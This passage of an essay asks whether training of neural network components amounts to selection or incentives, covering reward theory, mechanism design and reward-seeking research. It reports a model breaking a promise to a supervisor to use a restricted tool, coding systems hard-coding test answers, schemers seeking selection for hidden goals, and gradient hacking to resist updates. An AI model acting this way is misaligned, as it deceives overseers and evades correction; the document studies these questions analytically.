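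So the gate has the same structure as the Bayesian learner, but a subnetwork would also need a way to gain from sabotaging its rival. If it harmed the rival inside the network, say by degrading a signal they both use, the shared loss would rise from about 0.22 to 0.80, and gradient descent would push the weights that caused the rise in the direction that lowers the loss. The subnetwork would gain only if the sabotage worked through something the gradient doesn't account for, such as the choice of later training data.

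Many large language models use a router, which sends each token to a few subnetworks called experts. Only those experts get a training signal from processing the token, so an expert that isn't selected stops improving. This resembles survival more than anything in an ordinary layer does. But designers often add a penalty for uneven use, which discourages a few experts from taking most of the tokens, and the experts usually pass numbers to later layers instead of making forecasts, so the Bayesian formula doesn't carry over exactly.

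The last hidden layer in the experiment on useful units has even less of this structure. Its outgoing weights don't have to add up to a fixed total, so one unit's weight can grow without another's shrinking.

### Whether training is selection at all

Arthur (2026) argues in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* that adaptation requires features that vary at random, some states that last longer than others, and enough memory that each state lasts about as long as the one before it. On this account, adaptation doesn't require reproduction or a population, so the comparison with evolution may apply to components even though they don't reproduce.

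Arthur's main example is a single combination lock, which has no offspring. Its 23 letter wheels have to spell METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. At one random guess per second, finding the phrase would take about 10^25 years. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes when the wheels have to be solved in order, and about a minute and a half when they can be solved in any order.

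Arthur includes neural networks among the systems the theory covers, so the lack of reproduction doesn't refute the argument. But the lock also shows how little we can infer about interests from the theory. A wheel stops turning when its letter is right because the rules require it to, and no wheel can gain at the expense of another.

A component can also last without having influence. Without weight decay, a permanently inactive ReLU unit is about as persistent as a unit can be, but it contributes nothing. Anyone arguing from survival therefore has to specify whether a pattern "survives" by staying the same or by having an effect.

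Overlap between components is a bigger problem. Suppose a network's output is a × b + b × c, where the patterns a × b and b × c share the weight b. With a = 1, b = 1 and c = −3, the first pattern contributes 1 and the second contributes −3. If the target is 1, the first pattern moves the output toward the target and the second moves it away. One gradient step, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.05, changes the weights to 1.15, 0.7 and −2.85. The loss falls from 4.5 to about 2.4, but the useful pattern's contribution also falls, from 1 to about 0.81.

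The useful pattern lost influence because it shared a weight with a harmful one. This undermines the claim that patterns gain or lose influence through their own effects. A gene's frequency can similarly depend on the effects of genes close to it on the chromosome, but reproduction can eventually separate them. A gradient step changes the shared weight without separating the patterns.

Another objection is that selection picks among existing variants, while a gradient edits a pattern directly. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, found that this difference can disappear. They studied a method that makes random changes to a network's weights and uses the loss to decide which changes to keep. As the changes get smaller, the method becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and its average over many independent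 runs becomes equivalent to gradient descent without the noise. In simulations, they found the same correspondence with changes of ordinary size.

This is a good reply to the claim that gradient descent can't be a form of selection. But each variant in that method is a full setting of the network's weights, and all are scored by the same loss, so the result doesn't show that the network's parts compete with one another.

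Editing also makes it harder to say what has survived. Alchian's travellers either stay on their roads or run out of fuel, but when training moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.35, we could say that it weakened the old pattern or replaced it with a better one. If the pattern is the weight's exact value, almost nothing survives a single step, but if it is the role the weight plays, the edit may preserve it.

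### Patterns that cause their own selection

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which applies the argument to an AI system's motivations. They use "cognitive patterns" to mean whatever inside the system drives its choices. Their causal diagram shows the possible consequences of those choices, one of which is that the pattern still has influence once people start using the system. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to have this influence are those whose actions in training do most to bring it about.

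*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by one of the two, describes three kinds of pattern that selection could favor. Fitness-seekers aim to be selected, or aim for something closely tied to selection, such as reward. Schemers have a different long-term goal and seek selection as a means to it. Kludges have a collection of narrower aims that happened to score well in training, such as telling users what they want to hear.

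A fitness-seeker, a schemer and a kludge behave identically in training when each performs at its best. Suppose a coding system can pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the program. A fitness-seeker does this to get the reward, a schemer does it to remain influential, and a kludge does it because that is how it responds to tests. They would behave differently if a new and very different way to get reward appeared after training. The fitness-seeker would probably take it, the schemer would take it only if it served its long-term goal, and the kludge would probably carry on as before.

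The kludge is a problem for the argument from selection to interests. It has as much of a de facto interest in being selected as the other two, because selection favoured it for the same behaviour. But that interest is very little help in predicting what the kludge will do in new conditions, just as knowing where the fuel used to be is little help in predicting where a traveller will turn when the fuel moves. To predict the kludge's behaviour, we need to know what the pattern aims at, if anything.

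The model also assumes that training can credit a pattern for its own effects, which overlapping weights can prevent. The outcome also depends on whether selection acts on components or whole systems. In an online discussion of planning processes inside an AI system, one participant suggested that only processes that protect their own future use will survive. Another replied that selection among whole systems works against this, because a system that lost all its quick habits and kept only slow deliberation wouldn't last long. Selection on hosts puts the same kind of pressure on symbionts.

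The later post says that the model leaves out the effects of an AI system reflecting on its own motives, and that these effects could turn out to be the main cause of those motives. It also predicts something like cultural evolution once AI systems are stable enough and can remember more and communicate better. Much of what people want comes from their culture rather than from selection on their ancestors' behaviour, so a theory of selection in training could miss much of what shapes an AI system's motives.

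A reader of the post also questioned whether training ends at deployment. Developers may already rate some of what a model does in internal use and train on the results. If so, selection continues after deployment, and a pattern that would act differently only once it was safe from modification may never do so.

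## The objection that components are trained and not incentivized

A critic can accept everything so far about prices, payoffs and selection and still object that nobody has offered a component anything. Selection can explain how a component came to do what it does, but an incentive is supposed to explain why a participant does one thing when it could have done another.

Suppose a shop manager announces on Friday that the commission on umbrellas will double on Monday. On Monday morning, a salesperson moves the umbrellas to the front of the shop, before earning any extra money. The salesperson understood the offer, compared two ways of arranging the shop and picked one. The same salesperson later collects the commission.

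The hidden unit in the two-unit chain, by contrast, did nothing in order to raise its weight from 0.5 to 0.55, and it gained nothing from the change. On this view, an incentive gives a lasting participant a reason to choose an action, while a gradient changes the participant directly. If nothing in a network can gain anything, every network is trivially incentive compatible, including the badly designed ones.

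### Biscuits and breeding

Two essays on reinforcement learning made this case about whole models. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, argues that the model never receives the score used to train it. The model acts through several episodes, a reward function scores them, and gradient descent changes the parameters to make the high-scoring actions more likely. If the model were conscious, it would wake without memories, act for a while, black out, and wake again slightly altered. Ringer thinks this procedure is misdescribed by the common story that people reward a model for actions they approve of, and the model learns to fool them to get more reward.

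Ringer compares this training to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. This eventually produces dogs that sit on command, even though none of them was ever rewarded for sitting, unlike in the common comparison to giving a dog a biscuit when it sits.

Ringer also discusses CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent still ran to the right. The reward had favoured "go to the coin" and "go right" equally. Similarly, a dog that has always earned biscuits by fetching slippers from under the stairs may keep looking there after somebody moves the slippers. CoinRun shows that a reward can fail to distinguish between two habits, but incentives have the same problem.

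Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI system puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the system later works out what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press the button, because training strengthened its interest in rubbish, not in button presses. Turner also rejects the argument that selecting for reward must produce something that wants reward. If the system earns reward only by reaching a goal that is also the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for seeking reward.

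A model that never receives reward could still aim at it. Ringer says that a learned goal can't be "get more reward" because the model never sees any, but people can aim at things they will never see, such as a good reputation after their death. Turner limits the argument to one family of training methods and leaves open what happens when training starts from a language model, which is a large exception today. A language model has already processed a great deal of text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

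### From whole models to parts

The objection is in one respect stronger for parts of a network than for a whole model. A language model can read a notice that the scoring has changed, but the hidden unit in the chain receives only one number as input, and that number is the same whether or not the engineer plans to change the loss.

But this tells us little about the whole. A dog will sit for a biscuit and the salesperson will respond to a commission, even though the connections between their neurons change through a process that looks more like training than a response to incentives. So a whole can respond to incentives even if none of its parts do, and showing that a language model responds to incentives wouldn't show that its attention heads do.

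### Three tests

The objection relies on three features of an ordinary incentive, and each suggests a test:

- Announcement: does behaviour change when somebody announces a new payoff, before any payment or update?
- Persistence: does the party that acted still exist when the payment arrives, and does it receive anything?
- Refusal: could the party decline to take part?

| Case | Announcement | Persistence | Refusal |
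|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson on commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, by resigning |
| Dog trained with treats | Partly, if it can see or smell the treat | Yes | Yes, by walking away |
| Dog bred for sitting | No | The dog survives, but breeding pays it nothing | No |
| Firm under competition | Yes, if its managers notice the change | Yes, unless it fails | Yes, by leaving the market |
| Component in training | No | It continues in altered form and receives nothing | No |
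| Frozen component | No | It continues unchanged and receives nothing | No |

A dog trained with treats is an intermediate case. *Where Do We Stand in the Domestic Dog (Canis familiaris) Positive-Emotion Assessment* describes two studies in which dogs ran faster along a runway to reach a food they preferred. The dogs ran before they ate, so they were responding to food they expected. A larger amount of food didn't make them run faster, so they didn't respond to every improvement in the offer.

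Whether a firm passes the announcement test depends on its managers. The firm in Kenton and colleagues' example passes because it would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. Alchian's firms could fail the test and still look well adapted as a group.

The announcement test is stricter than the one in *Discovering Agents*, which asks whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on ice that slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, the mouse finds it 70% of the time by going right and 30% by going left. If somebody reverses the odds, the mouse should go left, and it may learn this through repeated trials. A component in training can also adapt through repeated updates, so it passes this test even though it fails the announcement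 test.

The announcement test comes closest to what makes something an incentive. The other two tests matter less than they seem to. A conscript can't resign but may still work harder for a weekend's leave, and a dying person may work for money that will go to their children. Refusal matters mainly for the participation constraint, which assumes that an agent can choose not to take part.

### Whether changing the learner matters

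One reply is that payment changes people too. A salesperson who earns a large commission in June remembers it in July, and that memory is a physical change in the brain. Animal trainers define a reward by its effects. Bremhorst, Bütler and colleagues (2018) explain in *Incentive motivation in pet dogs* that a reward is a reinforcer if it increases or maintains the behaviour that it follows. This definition doesn't involve wanting anything, and a gradient update might satisfy it.

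As the reply says, training and incentives can both change the learner. But after learning from June's commission, the salesperson can also respond to a notice in July before any more money arrives. The loss can affect what the hidden unit does only by changing its weight.

Another reply is that breeding is a poor comparison for gradient descent. A breeder only has to see which dogs sit and needn't know how their brains work, whereas backpropagation uses the slope of the loss for every weight. This is a fair criticism of Ringer's comparison, but only the training procedure uses that extra information. The component still can't use it to choose anything.

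One reply is that the designer uses the same mathematics whether components are trained or incentivized. For example, proper scoring rules worked for both forecasters and Balduzzi's neurons.

Research on contracts supports this reply when the rules stay fixed, but the reply fails when they change. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a worker who learns from past pay instead of calculating the best response to a contract. If the employer offers the same contract every day, it earns essentially the same from this worker as from one who calculates.

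### What happens when the rules change

Suppose a component has one weight, and its loss is half the squared difference between that weight and a target of 1. Training has brought the weight to 1. The engineer then changes the target to −1 and continues training with a learning rate of 0.1. Each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the weight goes to 0.8, then 0.62, and first becomes negative on the seventh update. A participant who knew the new target and could choose the weight would set it to −1 immediately.

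This delay can change which mechanism is best. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer who nearly always picks the bid that has earned the most so far. Many standard learning algorithms behave this way, and researchers call them mean-based.

In a version of their example with dollar values, a seller offers a buyer an item on each of 600 days. The item is worth $25 to the buyer on half the days, $50 on a quarter and $100 on the rest, and the buyer keeps a separate running total for each value. The seller gives the item away for the first 300 days and then charges $100.

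On days when the item is worth $25, the buyer gained $25 during the free period and now loses $75. The buyer keeps paying on these days while their running total is positive, which lasts for about the first 100 days of charging. On $50 days, the buyer keeps paying until the end. The seller collects $10,000 in the first 100 days of charging and another $10,000 in the last 200, when the buyer pays on about half the days.

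| Seller's plan | Revenue from a buyer who responds to today's price | Revenue from a mean-based buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Charge just under $25 every day | About $15,000 | About $15,000 |
| Give the item away for 300 days, then charge $100 | At most about $7,500 | About $20,000 |

The seller does better with a fixed price when the buyer responds at once, and with the free period when the buyer is mean-based. With a more elaborate set of options, the seller could get nearly all of the $30,000 the items are worth. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

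Braverman and colleagues also designed a learner that is harder to exploit. It checks whether it would have done better by behaving as it does on days when the item is worth less. Against that buyer, the seller can't do noticeably better than the best fixed price. To know whether a buyer can be exploited, the seller therefore needs to know how it learns.

Guruganesh and colleagues found a similar effect with workers. Suppose a successful day is worth $600 to an employer. Full effort costs the worker $300 and always succeeds, half effort costs $100 and succeeds half the time, and idleness costs nothing and never succeeds. With the best fixed bonus, the employer nets an average of $200 a day. The employer could instead pay slightly more than $400 per success for the first half of the job and nothing afterward.

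A mean-based worker works at full effort while the bonus lasts, then at half effort until the job ends, because the past gains from half effort still outweigh the new losses. The employer averages about $250 a day. A worker who responded to the change immediately would stop working when the bonus ended, leaving the employer with about $100 a day. The employer's advantage over a fixed bonus shrinks if it doesn't know how long the job will last. In some other cases, a changing contract leaves both sides better off.

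*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) finds that reducing the problem to one about best responses, by steering a mean-based learner until it behaves like a participant who calculates them, brings an exponential overhead.

Economists design mechanisms for these buyers and workers even though they don't respond to an announced payoff, so mechanism design can still apply to a participant that fails the announcement test. But the buyers can bid zero and keep what they gain, which a component can't do. A component's delay can also be much shorter. In the one-weight example, the weight would take seven updates to change sign whether it had been at 1 for a thousand updates or a million.

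### Language models and announced rewards

Recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a whole language model respond more to what it believes will earn reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. It tested whether the model followed its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, when what the grader rewarded differed from what the developer wanted.

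The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. This disagreement mattered because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users wanted the same thing.

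In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing tasks | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

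This is close to the announcement test. The documents changed the model's weights, but the training only taught the model to predict their text, and the model received no reward under the new rules. One example involves no change to the weights. The companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a late checkpoint that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example for illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. They also warn that models can recognise such notices as tests.

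These results are evidence against Ringer's claim that a model can't learn to aim at reward, but they are consistent with the point that reward never reaches the model, since the model responds to information about reward. They also don't directly test Turner's prediction. Turner defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward, but in the promise test the grader supposedly rewarded completing the task.

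Other evidence fits the training view better. The early checkpoint was much less sensitive to the documents. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can cheat out of narrow habit, such as always adding an instruction to skip difficult tests, without reasoning about reward. They examined two models that other researchers had trained to cheat. Both had learned to exploit their tests, but the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in one and much less in the other. Cheating alone therefore doesn't show how strongly a model responds to announced rewards.

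The method also has limits. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a follow-up by members of the team, says that nobody broadly compared the trained models with the originals on unrelated tasks, so training on the documents might have changed them in unintended ways. It also says that current models probably try to please graders for its own sake, but that there is no clear way yet to distinguish this from pleasing them to achieve some further goal.

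Some earlier evidence suggests that this sensitivity affects later training. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and others, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. One possible explanation is that training taught the model what graders reward in particular settings but left its aims much the same. Employers have a similar problem when staff learn which rules the inspector checks.

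### What is known about components

The announcement test requires no experiment for most components. The first module in Wang and colleagues' split image network, for example, receives only a picture, so a new local classifier could affect it only through an update.

A component inside a language model might receive more relevant information. Højmark and colleagues summarise two findings by Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found different internal representations for environments that were easier and harder to exploit. When they steered the model's activity against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

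This is good evidence that some parts of these models carry information about what is rewarded and that other parts use it. But it doesn't show that any part responds to a payoff of its own. Similarly, the salesperson's memory of Friday's announcement affects what happens on Monday, but the commission is an incentive for the salesperson, not for the memory.

Researchers could test whether a component responds to incentives by giving it a payoff different from the rest of the model's, freezing all the weights, and then indicating through the component's inputs that its payoff had changed. They would check whether its output shifted toward what the new payoff rewards, even if this lowered the rest of the model's payoff. There doesn't seem to be any published experiment of this kind.

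### Acting on a forecast of the next update

The distinction between training and incentives would be less clear if a system predicted how an update would change it and behaved differently beforehand because of that prediction. Researchers call it gradient hacking when a system tries to influence its own training in this way.

Such a system would pass the announcement test, but it might treat the update as a threat instead of a payment. In Turner's button argument, for example, a system that cares about putting rubbish away might leave the button alone because it realises that pressing the button would make it care about button presses instead. Such a system could also refuse unwanted updates to a limited extent by avoiding the behaviour that leads to them.

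It is less clear how a component could do this. EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* argues that the usual picture is confused. In that picture, an agent inside a larger network makes the network's output worse unless training serves the agent's goal. One difficulty is that gradient descent can also change the agent's own weights. If the agent raises the loss, gradient descent may lower it by weakening the agent, and the agent would have to prevent this using only the parts of the network it can affect.
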